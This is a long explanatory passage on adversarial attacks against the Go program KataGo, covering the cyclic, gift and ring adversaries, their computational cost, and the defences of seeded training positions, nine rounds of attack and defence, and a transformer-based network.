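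cp39 had trained on about 0.2% as many positions as the 2022 network and still made beginners' mistakes. cp127 was KataGo's strongest 20-block network. Wang and colleagues estimate that an older 15-block network would have a rating of about 4,400 with 80,000 visits per move, some 550 points above the best human, so cp127 should also be superhuman with enough search. The 2022 network has an estimated rating of 2,738 without any search, about the level of a weak professional.

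### Trying an attack on a different checkpoint

While training the original cyclic adversary, Wang and colleagues kept testing it against patched versions of all three checkpoints without search. It quickly learned to beat cp39, but the same play did badly against cp127 and the 2022 network. Later versions that beat the 2022 network also beat cp127, but they won far less often against cp39.

The team's Go expert doubts that cp39 was better at recognizing the danger. When cp39 is far ahead, it often captures the adversary's loose stones even though other moves would gain more points, and some of these captures happen to save its large group. Human beginners also make unnecessary defensive moves, because they can't tell when defense is needed. As a player improves, it wastes fewer moves and loses this accidental protection, so a network can become easier to exploit by getting better at Go.

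The pass adversary also became specialized. It trained first against cp127 and finally against the 2022 network, by which point its win rate against cp127 had fallen to about 22%. Wang and colleagues then trained separate adversaries against these two checkpoints, and each did better against its own victim. If training only removed weaknesses, an adversary that beat the 2022 network should have done at least as well against the weaker cp127. They conclude that different checkpoints have their own vulnerabilities.

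A failed attack doesn't prove that a network lacks the weakness. The gift adversary, which Tseng and colleagues trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network had only four visits per move. Wu then checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudge the gift positions too. The adversary had learned to lead one particular network into those positions, and the same play probably didn't lead other networks there. So the low win rates against cp39 and cp127 show that the attacks changed, but they are weaker evidence that the underlying weaknesses changed.

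Some weaknesses did shrink. Without search or the patch, cp127 lost every game to the program that plays around the edge of the board, while the 2022 network lost 45% of its games as Black. cp127 also lost every game to a program that plays random moves anywhere. Like the pass adversary, these crude programs rely mostly on KataGo passing too early. The pass adversary still beat the 2022 network almost every time. KataGo had therefore become much better at avoiding this mistake against random play, but no safer against an opponent trained to cause it.

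### A bigger network trained on the same games

KataGo's developers train networks of several sizes on one shared pool of self-play games. The 60-block network in the table came out on 16 December 2022, just as Wu was adding cyclic positions to that pool, and had trained without them. It had more than twice as many parameters as the 2022 network but only 5% more training data. Of all the KataGo networks that have been compared, these two come closest to differing only in size.

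Wang and colleagues report that the 60-block network lost all 50 of its games to the original cyclic adversary with 200 visits per move. The adversary had never trained against a network with more than 40 blocks. The 95% confidence interval for the adversary's win rate starts at 93%, so the larger network clearly had the weakness too.

The test can't show whether the extra size helped a little. The adversary wins 97% of its games against the 2022 network even at 4,096 visits, so it would presumably win nearly all of them at 200, and a moderate improvement might not show up in the results. It would be fairer to give both networks enough search to win some games, or to train a new adversary against each.

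Once the cyclic positions were in the pool, the adversary's win rate against 40-block, 60-block and newer 18-block networks fell at roughly the same rate relative to the amount of training data. For this particular attack, the right examples seem to have mattered much more than a bigger network.

### Longer training at a fixed size

Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-block network from scratch as a control for an experiment with transformers, a different type of network. They kept its size fixed and added no cyclic positions to its training. They tested checkpoints against the original cyclic adversary and found that the network became vulnerable early and stayed vulnerable as it grew stronger. The run took only 121 GPU-days, so it doesn't show what happens after the tens of thousands of GPU-days that KataGo has used.

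A fixed adversary's win rate is also an imperfect measure of robustness, because it depends partly on how closely a network plays like the one the adversary trained against. In the transformer run, Tseng and colleagues twice switched to a larger network that started with random weights. The adversary's win rate dropped after each switch and rose again as the new network learned to play. The drops don't show that the new networks were robust, since a network with random weights doesn't play enough like KataGo for the adversary's strategy to work. Some of the rising vulnerability in the 10-block run may likewise have come from the network starting to play more like the adversary's training opponent.

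### What an attack costs

Training a new adversary against each network avoids this problem, and researchers can then measure how much computation the attack took. Tseng and colleagues define a program's training-compute robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without using more computation per move than the program. Any successful attack gives only an upper limit on this amount, because another attack might need less.

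In the table below, total compute includes training the adversary that the attackers started from. The next column covers only the new training. Percentages are shares of the compute used to train the victim.

| Victim | Victim's GPU-days | Adversary | Total GPU-days | New GPU-days only | Win rate | Victim's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21,681 | Original cyclic | 2,223 (10%) | 2,223 (10%) | 97% | 4,096 |
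| May 2023 | 25,888 | Original cyclic, retrained | 3,378 (13%) | 1,155 (4%) | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 (6%) | 1,697 (5%) | 91% | 512 |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | Continuous | 4,476 (13%) | 1,098 (3%) | 65% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | 41,511 | Large-ring | 3,671 (9%) | 293 (0.7%) | 75% | 4,096 |
| v9 | 28,296 | a9 | 7,337 (26%) | 1,005 (4%) | 59% | 4,096 |
| v9 | 28,296 | Atari | 1,401 (5%) | 1,237 (4%) | 81% | 512 |
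| v9 | 28,296 | Stall | 2,434 (9%) | 211 (0.7%) | 91% | 512 |
| Transformer | 563 | Original cyclic, retrained | 2,632 (467%) | 409 (73%) | 78% | 65,536 |

(All victims from May 2023 to v9 had trained against earlier attacks. v9's cost includes the adversaries it trained against.)

Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the original adversary took 10% as much compute as training the 2022 network, compared with Wang and colleagues' estimate of 14%. Both use the same figure for the adversary, but Tseng and colleagues' figure for the network is higher. KataGo's later self-play games used more search per move, so each training position took more compute to produce.

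KataGo's training compute nearly doubled between the 2022 network and the May 2024 network. The total compute used for a cyclic attack rose by about two thirds, and the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 75%. The positions Wu added to the training data may fully explain why the attack became harder.

Counting only the new training, the attack on the more heavily trained network did not take more computation. Retraining the original cyclic adversary against the transformer took 409 GPU-days. Training the large-ring adversary to beat the May 2024 network, which had about 74 times as much training as the transformer, took 293. These attacks had different starting points and victims, so the comparison is rough, but the second attack certainly didn't need 74 times as much computation.

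How much training an attack needs also depends on luck and technique. The continuous adversary took almost four times as much new training as the large-ring adversary, yet the large-ring adversary beats the December 2023 network more often at 65,536 visits (35% against 27%), although it never trained against that network. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the continuous adversary's slow training schedule and an unlucky choice of ring shape.

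Forecasts of how much compute an attack needs are unreliable for the same reason. Wang and colleagues guessed from their training curve that their adversary might need about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. A year later, after 293 GPU-days of further training, the same adversary won 75% of games against a stronger network that had received more defensive training.

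### Strength grows predictably with size

KataGo's history can't separate size from training, but smaller games allow cleaner experiments. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style agents of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, two games about completing a line of pieces. They gave each agent enough training to stop improving, and found that playing strength follows a power law:

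γ ∝ N^a

In this scaling law, an agent's strength γ is proportional to Nᵃ, where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. An agent with strength γ₁ beats one with strength γ₂ with probability γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂). An agent's Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ plus a constant, so doubling the network adds about 120 × a points. If a were 1, the doubled network would win two games out of three against the original.

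This is good evidence that bigger networks play better, but γ has the same limitation as Elo, and none of these agents had trained to exploit a particular opponent.

### Why rare positions stay weak

In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros looked at which positions such agents learn. They ranked the positions in the agents' games from most to least common and found that the frequency of the position at rank n is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1. This pattern, called Zipf's law, also describes how often words occur in a language. In a board game it comes mostly from branching, because every game passes through the starting position but each move divides the games among more continuations.

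The agents' value estimates were most accurate for the most common positions and got worse as positions became rarer. Neumann and Gros checked this in Connect Four with a solver, which calculates the true result under perfect play. The rare positions were easier because they tend to come late in the game, and the solver needed far less time for them. KataGo's failure with rings looks similar, because a ring in danger is easy for a human beginner to judge but rare in normal play.

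Bigger networks had lower errors in this test, but size may help slowly with rare positions. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of language models in which a network learns separate tasks in order of frequency and needs a fixed number of parameters for each. If a task's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank in that order, a network needs about 100 times as many parameters to learn a task 100 times rarer than the rarest one it has learned so far. By comparison, KataGo's parameters grew 47-fold from cp39 to the 2022 network.

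That calculation is only a rough guide. Neumann and Gros found that errors rise gradually with rank, without the sharp cut-off the theory predicts. Exact positions are also a poor substitute for tasks, because almost every Go position after the opening is new. What matters is how often a type of position, such as a ring with few liberties, occurs.

Self-play does little to correct a network's rare mistakes, but an adversary can make them common. Suppose a trap arises in one self-play game in 10,000 and the program always loses when it does. Fixing the mistake would raise the program's rating by less than a tenth of an Elo point, far too little to notice in KataGo's 200-game test. An adversary that can set the trap every time wins every game. Adding examples of the trap to the training data works by making it more common there, which a bigger network doesn't do.

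### Games in which bigger networks play worse

Larger networks aren't always stronger, even in ordinary play. Neumann and Gros found that in Checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings got higher ratings, so the original agents had not reached perfect play.

Players remove pieces from the board in both games, so many matches end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become unusually common in the training data. The larger Oware networks evaluated these endings more accurately than the smaller ones but evaluated openings less accurately. The largest network's error on early positions fell at first and then rose again late in training, so it seems to have lost some of what it had learned. The improvement on endings was not worth the loss on openings, since search can handle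 simple endings without much help from the network.

Go is unlikely to have this exact problem because its games end with full boards that rarely repeat. Removing the late positions from training didn't fix the problem in Oware, so the explanation is incomplete. Still, the result shows that a bigger network or longer training can make a program worse at one kind of position while its average error keeps falling.

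### What a controlled test would need

Almost everything that could affect exploitability changed during KataGo's history. From cp39 to the 2022 version, the network grew and its training data increased about 440-fold. Wu then added cyclic positions, increased the search used in self-play and changed the network's design. The May 2024 network is stronger than the 2022 version but has 26 million parameters, a little over half as many. Greater size therefore can't explain its lower loss rate against new adversaries, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from longer training.

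To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train networks of several sizes on the same games, without adding known attacks, and then train new adversaries against each with the same amount of computation. They would need several adversaries per network, because the results of a single run depend heavily on the weights it starts from. Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from the 2022 network's weights, and after 50 million training steps it had made no progress against that network.

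Neither they nor Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment. Neumann and Gros varied size in a controlled way, but they measured strength and prediction error rather than exploitability. Connect Four would be an easy place to start, because the trained networks are public and a solver can identify every position in which a network's move gives up a win.

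## Training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack

In mid-December 2022, Wu set a small share of KataGo's self-play games to start with a ring already on the board. The first of these positions were hand-written, based on the original cyclic adversary's strategy, and opened 0.08% of games. Online players then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo already started about 14% of its games from unusual positions, including the flying dagger, so rings are a small part of that collection.

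Two copies of KataGo play on from each hand-made position, which isn't labelled with a winner, and the network learns from the game as it would from any other. If one copy's search finds the capture of a ring of stones, the game is lost by the side the network had rated as almost certain to win, and training on that result corrects the value estimate. Training also gradually raises the priors of moves that threaten or save a ring. Wang and colleagues call this a mild form of adversarial training, because nearly all the games are still ordinary and KataGo keeps its normal strength.

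### The original attack stops working

The original cyclic adversary's win rate fell steadily after KataGo began training on the hand-made examples, though it took several hundred million training steps to collapse. By May 2023, the adversary won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against KataGo's newest 60-block network playing without search, according to the attackers' page *Early adversarial training*. With 32 visits per move, KataGo won all 50 games. *Early adversarial training* also reports that the network had become better at defending its ring, not just at avoiding rings.

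A bigger network or more ordinary training is unlikely to be the explanation. The last network before the seeded games, from December 2022, was the same size as the May 2023 network, which had used only about 12% more computation.

### The first two retrained adversaries

Wang and colleagues then trained the original cyclic adversary for another 168 million steps, this time against defended networks. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) with 100,000. The attack was still cyclic, but the ring had moved from a corner of the board to the middle of one side.

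KataGo had therefore learned to handle the original adversary's rings without learning a rule that covered this one. Wang and colleagues were somewhat hopeful, because each percentage point of win rate took more computation than it had against undefended networks. They thought it plausible that, after much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much computation to be practical.

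The December 2023 network was a fair test of that idea. Tseng and colleagues estimate it had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May network, counting all the training data since the seeded games began. They started from the adversary that had beaten the May network and kept training it against each new KataGo version for several months. This continuous adversary won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

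The continuous adversary builds almost the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary's shapes varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training on the seeded positions had stopped many of the other attacks from working.

Pelrine's attempts to copy this attack by hand support them up to a point. He failed more than 20 times against the December network at 512 visits before winning once. *Positional adversarial training* reports that he built the right shapes in the failed games, but KataGo detected the danger in time. In the game he won, he changed his last threat against the ring so that it also threatened to cut off and capture a tail of stones attached to it, which made it a valuable and natural move in its own right. KataGo correctly let the tail go, but then played elsewhere when it still had one move left to save the ring.

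### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the December network, this time starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings. They hoped it would find a different attack.

For a while the adversary mostly stalled. It drew out ko fights until games reached the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. At one point 59% of games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues began counting these games as losses, which cut the share to 22%. They then counted them as worse than any ordinary loss, which cut it to zero. The adversary then learned the gift attack, which won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits.

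The attack depends on a sequence that Go players call "sending two, returning one". A simplified version involves three points in a row, a, b and c, beside one of the adversary's dead groups. KataGo has a stone on b, and a and c are empty.

1. KataGo plays a. It now has a pair of stones whose last liberty is c.
2. The adversary plays c and captures both stones.
3. The adversary's new stone has one liberty, b. KataGo could capture it by playing there, but the board would then have a KataGo stone on b and nothing on a or c, exactly as before step 1. Superko forbids that.
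4. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary uses its next move to complete a second eye. The dead group is now alive.

The ordinary ko rule would allow the recapture, because it only forbids undoing the opponent's last move, and here the position repeats after three moves. Even under superko, KataGo can recapture if it first makes a threat elsewhere that the adversary has to answer, because the rest of the board has then changed and the recapture no longer repeats a position. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few such threats. In the game Pelrine won with it, he declined the first gift because KataGo could have threatened four of his stones.

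One of the adversary's games on the *Positional adversarial training* page shows how slowly the trap develops. By move 24, KataGo, playing White with 512 visits, estimates its chance of winning at 98%. Around moves 117 and 127, the adversary plays stones in White's territory that White should eventually capture. At move 206, KataGo first offers the adversary two stones to capture. Losing them would not matter yet, and KataGo repeats the offer several times in two parts of the board.

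At move 263, the adversary makes one eye for its dead group at the top. From then on, giving away stones there can bring the group back to life. KataGo gives away two at move 344. The adversary captures them, superko blocks the recapture, and at move 347 the group gets its second eye. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it gives away two more stones on the left. Another dead group comes back to life, and the adversary wins by 10.5 points.

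A human player would connect at c in the first place. KataGo makes the mistake even though it trained with superko and its network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids. That mark can only appear once the recapture is illegal, and by then KataGo has already given the stones away. To avoid losing them, the network has to predict two or three moves ahead that the recapture will be illegal.

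Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions don't vary when he changes the superko rule. His best guess is that it has overgeneralized, because treating shapes like the gift as harmless is nearly always right. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions, and these shapes come up fairly often in real games where the order of moves makes them harmless.

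This explains why KataGo evaluates giving up the stones as safe, but not why it chooses to do so. Tseng and colleagues point out that the move would gain KataGo nothing even without superko. Pelrine's difficulties at higher visit counts suggest that KataGo may play it when it finds no move more valuable. The weakness is unrelated to rings, and a year of training on ring positions did not remove it.

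### More positions, and a larger ring

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both the gift adversary and the continuous adversary to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tested the same adversaries again on the May 2024 network. With the original attack included, the results of adding positions look like this:

| Attack | Before KataGo trained on it | After KataGo trained on it |
|---|---|---|
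| Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits (2022 network) | 5.9% without search, 0% at 32 visits (May 2023) |
| Gift | 91% at 512 visits (December 2023) | 0% at 512 visits (May 2024) |
| Continuous | 65% at 4,096 visits (December 2023) | 3% at 4,096 visits (May 2024) |

The timing again suggests that the examples improved KataGo's defence. The continuous adversary beat every 18-block KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tried, from March 2023 onwards, until the first one trained on positions from that adversary's attack. Its win rate then dropped faster than the original adversary's had a year earlier. All these networks were the same size, and ordinary self-play had continued throughout.

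Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, this time against the May 2024 network. This produced the large-ring adversary, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 92%, for a retrained cyclic adversary against a defended network. It doesn't state how many visits the network used, and the main results table doesn't include the figure. The introduction also puts the adversary's training at 8% of the computation used for the defence, which most closely matches the attack on the May 2024 network. If the 92% comes from that attack, it must have been measured with fewer than 4,096 visits. KataGo would then have been searching less than in the 75% result, so the two figures shouldn't be compared directly.

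The large-ring adversary also beats older 18-block networks, including the one from December 2023, so the seeded positions probably didn't create this weakness. It already existed while the continuous adversary was perfecting its one shape, so that adversary's narrow style is weaker evidence that the set of attacks is shrinking than it first seemed. Pelrine also found the larger ring much easier to copy by hand than the continuous adversary's shape.

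### Why the problem can be mostly fixed and still unsolved

In his interview with Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He also called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all such positions. The interview page is undated, but the interviewer says the research on rings came out a year or two earlier, so the conversation probably took place around 2024. Wu may therefore not have been describing the networks of 2026.

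Tseng and colleagues are more pessimistic. They stress that new attacks keep succeeding with a small fraction of the computation used to train KataGo, and that even the defended networks make mistakes an amateur would avoid.

The two assessments mostly measure different things. Wu is describing the share of known positions that KataGo gets right, but an adversary needs only one type of position that KataGo gets wrong and a way to reach it.

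Wu explains why training always leaves some positions that the network gets wrong. Capturing races vary in how many liberties each group has, how many of those they share, the size of the eyes, whether there is a ko, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. A ring can occur in combination with any of these. Suppose, for illustration, that six such features each have five possible values, which makes 15,625 types of position. A network that gets 99.9% of them right still fails on about 16. An adversary that can steer the game into one of those could win nearly every time, and adding that type to the training data would still leave about 15 others.

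Wu says people can usually apply the idea to new cases after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples across many of the combinations. The retrained adversaries are good evidence for this. To a human, their rings all pose the same problem, solved by capturing the stones inside before the ring runs out of liberties.

Tseng and colleagues compare the attacker's computation with all the computation used to train KataGo, most of which went into playing Go well. The seeded games alone took very little. KataGo used about 2,800 V100 GPU-days between the last undefended network and the May 2023 one. If a seeded game takes about as much computation as any other, 0.08% of that is roughly 2 GPU-days, and 0.3% is about 8. Retraining the adversary to beat the May 2023 network took 1,155 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues agree that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation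 compared with finding a new one.

The defender's apparent advantage is limited because Wu can only add positions after somebody has found the attack. Everyone using an older network stays vulnerable until they download a new one. The estimate also leaves out the work of collecting the positions, which came from Go players and the attackers' game records.

Wang and colleagues hoped that the attacks would come to require too much computation, but this has not happened so far. By May 2024, KataGo had received 4.7 times as much adversarial training as a year earlier, yet retraining the attacker to beat it took only about a quarter as much new computation as the first round had. Even if this one success was lucky, it shows that KataGo could still be beaten with little computation despite the added training.

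These results also don't show how the newest networks would do. KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger 28-block design in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues left it out because their modified version of KataGo would have needed more engineering work to run it.

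## Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions can only protect KataGo against attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process with a method they call iterated adversarial training. They trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds, hoping to continue until no attacks were left to find. The last victim and last adversary are the v9 and a9 in the earlier tables.

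### The training loop

The loop starts with the 2022 KataGo network as v0 and the original cyclic adversary as a0. The first round has two steps:

1. v0 continues training, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of a0 and 82% against itself. When its win rate against a0 levels off, Tseng and colleagues pick the best checkpoint, which becomes v1.
2. a0 trains against a frozen copy of v1 by victim-play. It stops when it wins most of its games at a target number of visits, or when it reaches a compute limit, and becomes a1.

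The next round trains v1 against a1, and so on. No victim trained against a9, which served to test v9.

Tseng and colleagues chose to play 18% of the games against the adversary after trying many mixtures. When self-play supplied 80% or less of the training data, the victim often became much weaker at ordinary Go. At 95% or more, it was slower to learn to resist the attack. They settled on 90%, which self-play can supply with only 82% of the games because the victim learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary.

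Wu's seeded games make up well under 1% of KataGo's self-play, and people who know Go well have to pick their starting positions. The attack-and-defence loop doesn't require that knowledge. It also gives the victim an opponent trained to carry out the attack, whereas in a seeded game one copy of KataGo has to find the capture itself. But the loop uses games less efficiently, because each one has to build up to the ring from an empty board.

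### Every adversary against every victim

Tseng and colleagues played every adversary against every victim. With at least 16 visits per move, a victim usually beats the adversary it has just trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, it quickly learns to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary. Victims probably still beat the earlier adversaries because games from every earlier round stayed in their training data. New adversaries usually beat the older victims too, so the two sides weren't just cycling through the same strategies.

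But the victims rarely won 100% of their games, even against opponents that play very badly. In the first round, the victim's win rate stopped rising after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 GPU-days didn't get it to 100%. In the last round, with 300 visits, v9 won about 97% of its games against a8. With 8 visits, it won only 49% at first and 74% by the end. With one visit, every victim was still easy to attack. The networks therefore still misjudged many of these positions, and their defence depended partly on search.

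### The last adversary and a fresh one

Tseng and colleagues report in their introduction that a9 wins 90% of its games against v9, but they don't give v9's visits there. v9 probably used a few hundred, since a9 won 59% of games when v9 used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. Training a9, including all its predecessors, took 26% as much computation as training v9. a9 also won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, despite never having trained against it.

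An outside attacker would not have the eight intermediate victims to train against. To simulate such an attacker, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, from before it discovered rings, and trained it directly against v9. The resulting "atari adversary" won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using just under 5% of the computation used to train v9. After about 500 GPU-days it was winning over 60% at 256 visits, faster progress than the original adversary made against the 2022 network.

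With more search, v9 did much better. The atari adversary stopped improving after a total of 1,401 GPU-days, by which point it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had won 94% against the patched 2022 network at the same number of visits after 1,206 GPU-days. This is the best evidence that the nine rounds helped, although it compares only two training runs. The original adversary had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, so the atari adversary might have done the same with more training.

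### Different rings, same answer

All nine adversaries in the series capture a ring, but they build it in different ways:

- a1 puts a small living group inside the ring and gets the victim to make an eye.
- a2 makes the inside group very large.
- a4 to a6 take territory first and let the victim invade it. The invading stones cut off a small group at the edge and form a ring around it.
- a7 and a8 build inside groups that contain kos.
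- a9 starts with kos too, then switches to a compact diamond of four stones.

*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' website, describes one of a9's wins against v9 with 65,536 visits. The adversary completes its diamond at move 39, and v9 has closed a ring around it by move 80. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring, finishing at move 193. By then v9 can't save its stones, and it loses them at move 231.

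The atari adversary exploits the bamboo joint, a usually strong shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one point, the owner connects on the other. The adversary gets v9 to build a ring held together by several of these joints, and leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. In one game, the adversary starts threatening to split the joints at move 217. v9 connects at moves 218 and 220, which uses up the ring's liberties. After v9 makes another mistake at move 222, the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

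A person can answer all these attacks in the usual way, by capturing the stones inside the ring, which have few liberties and no good defence. Against the atari adversary, capturing one of the loose stones also works, but it is most important not to fill the ring's own liberties. Tseng and colleagues think someone who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. However, v9 trained against nine adversaries, including the original, and still lost to a9's diamond.

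### Whether a person would do better

Tseng and colleagues turn this comparison into a standard they call human robustness. Their definition uses an imaginary all-knowing observer who watches the program play and may hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the observer can never find moments when that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

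The word "consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes the accidental protection that beginners get from unnecessary captures. The set of opponents has to be specified because someone could otherwise invent an opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a human move, and no program could pass against it.

Being asked may itself be a hint, since Go players find a good move more easily in a puzzle, where they know there is one to find, than in a game. The hint could matter in a difficult position, but amateurs can defend against these attacks virtually every time, so v9 fails even the weakest version of the standard. The undefended 2022 network fails it too, so nine rounds of training made no difference by this measure.

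### What it costs to beat v9

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train a successful attacker, and it can reflect partial progress. If success means winning half the games, this measure never exceeds the computation used to train the program itself, because an exact copy would win half the games.

For v9, ordinary Go already gives a lower bound on the attacker's success: the 2022 network took 77% as much computation to train and wins 66% of their games when both use 4,096 visits. a9 reduces the cost to 26%. At 512 visits, the atari adversary reduces it to 5%. (Its 600 visits stay within the definition's limit on computation per move, because about half of them use its own much smaller network.)

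The original adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days of training to beat the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, and a9 needed 7,337 to beat v9, or 3.3 times as many. But a9's total includes all the compute used for a1 to a8, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that 420 of those GPU-days went to an unnecessary stage of a4's training. Someone who already had a8 could have trained a9 in 1,005 GPU-days.

The 66% also shows that v9 became weaker at ordinary Go, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, though it is still far stronger than any human. Making v9 more robust may not have caused this drop, because Tseng and colleagues simplified the experiment by switching off several features of KataGo's normal training, including handicap games and random changes to komi.

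### Too few attacks or the wrong method

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them:

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
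| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The ratio is closer to 15 without a9, which no victim used for training. Either way, the attacks were the bottleneck, and the later ones were also weak. From round 6 onwards, the victims used 300 visits per move while training against adversaries that had never faced a victim using more than 64. v9 won 97% of its games against these adversaries throughout the last round, so it had few losses to learn from. Tseng and colleagues doubt that training against such weak adversaries helps much.

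Another result fits this explanation. The continuous adversary, which had trained only against Wu's networks, did worse against each successive victim from v0 to v4, so the early rounds gave some protection against an attack from outside the loop. The victims stopped improving against it after v4, at about the point when the adversaries in the loop stopped learning to beat victims that used a lot of search. The timing could be a coincidence, but it suggests that better attacks would have made the later rounds more useful.

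Nine examples were too few for the network to learn the general rule, though a person needs only one or two. The experiment doesn't show whether the network needs many more examples or will never learn the rule this way. On average, a round took 568 GPU-days for the attack and 31 for the defence. At those rates, a thousand rounds would take about 31,000 GPU-days of defence, which is less than KataGo's May 2024 network took to train, but about 568,000 GPU-days of attack. Even a thousand attacks might leave gaps if the network has to learn thousands of combinations of ring, eye and ko almost separately, as Wu's account of capturing races suggests.

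### Proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, so they want ways to find attacks with less computation. One candidate is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker alters the numbers inside the network instead of the stones on the board, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. This could avoid playing huge numbers of games to find each attack. In *Beyond the Board*, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) also hope that it would help programs generalize from the attacks they have seen. However, the altered numbers may not correspond to any position that can occur in Go, so the network might learn to resist errors that no opponent could cause.

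Nobody appears to have since published a test of latent adversarial training in Go, or a rerun of the nine rounds with an attack that needs less compute. Related work has looked for positions that a program misjudges. *Search-contempt* (2025) changes the search in chess self-play to reach more positions that the network evaluates badly, which ordinary search tends to avoid. These positions are added to the training data so that the next network can learn from them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that finds varied situations in which a program fails, without training an adversary. A Go version might supply starting positions like Wu's automatically, but it would not show whether an opponent could steer a real game into them.

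*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) starts self-play games from selected mid-game positions and includes tests on 9×9 Go. It measures playing strength, not resistance to adversaries. A 9×9 board would also be poorly suited to testing for this weakness, because a9's attack only starts to work on 11×11 boards and the atari adversary's on 15×15.

Outside Go, *GPT-Red* (2026) trained language models and their attackers together, and the models became steadily better at resisting attacks held back for testing.

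Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that train a population of players or aim directly at an equilibrium, and defences that keep updating the program while it is in use. All their adversaries attack a program that stays fixed, and one that learned from each loss might block an attack before the adversary perfected it. But an attacker can download a KataGo network and practise in private, so the public version would not face the attack until it was finished. An updating defence makes more sense for a program that runs only on its owner's servers, where the owner can see the attacker's practice games. Even that program would have to learn quickly, because Pelrine needed only three attempts to beat the December 2023 network with the large ring.

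## Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer

Wu's hand-made positions and the nine rounds of attack and defence changed KataGo's training data but not its network design. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, which are also common in image recognition. Fine Art and Golaxy, two closed-source programs that lose to the cyclic attack, probably do too. If convolution causes the weakness, extra training examples might only move it from one kind of ring to another. To test whether convolution was the cause, Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program around a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models.

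### How information crosses the board

A convolutional network keeps a list of numbers for every point on the board. Each layer recalculates a point's numbers from those at that point and its eight neighbours, using the same formula everywhere. Information therefore moves at most one point per layer, so it needs 18 layers to get from one corner of a 19×19 board to the opposite one. The 2022 KataGo network has 40 blocks with two such layers each, enough to cross the board four times. Wu also gave KataGo some layers that summarize the whole board at once.

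KataGo's network can take in a whole ring, but convolution was suspected of making some rules much easier to learn than others. Each layer combines neighbouring points, so the network might learn to judge groups by passing information from stone to stone. According to Tseng and colleagues, Wu suggested that KataGo had learned such a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, and that the method fails on larger groups. This would fit his suspicion that the network miscounts a ring's liberties.

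Each layer's 3×3 window is called a kernel. The team that attacked KataGo had already informally tried networks with larger kernels and saw no improvement. But they trained these networks on KataGo's old self-play games, in which both players had the same blind spot. A larger kernel also still favours nearby points, so the trial was inconclusive.

Transformers use attention, which lets distant points exchange information directly. Tseng and colleagues' network pads the board to 20×20 and divides it into 100 patches of 2×2 points. For each patch i, it calculates three lists of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The patch then receives

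Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

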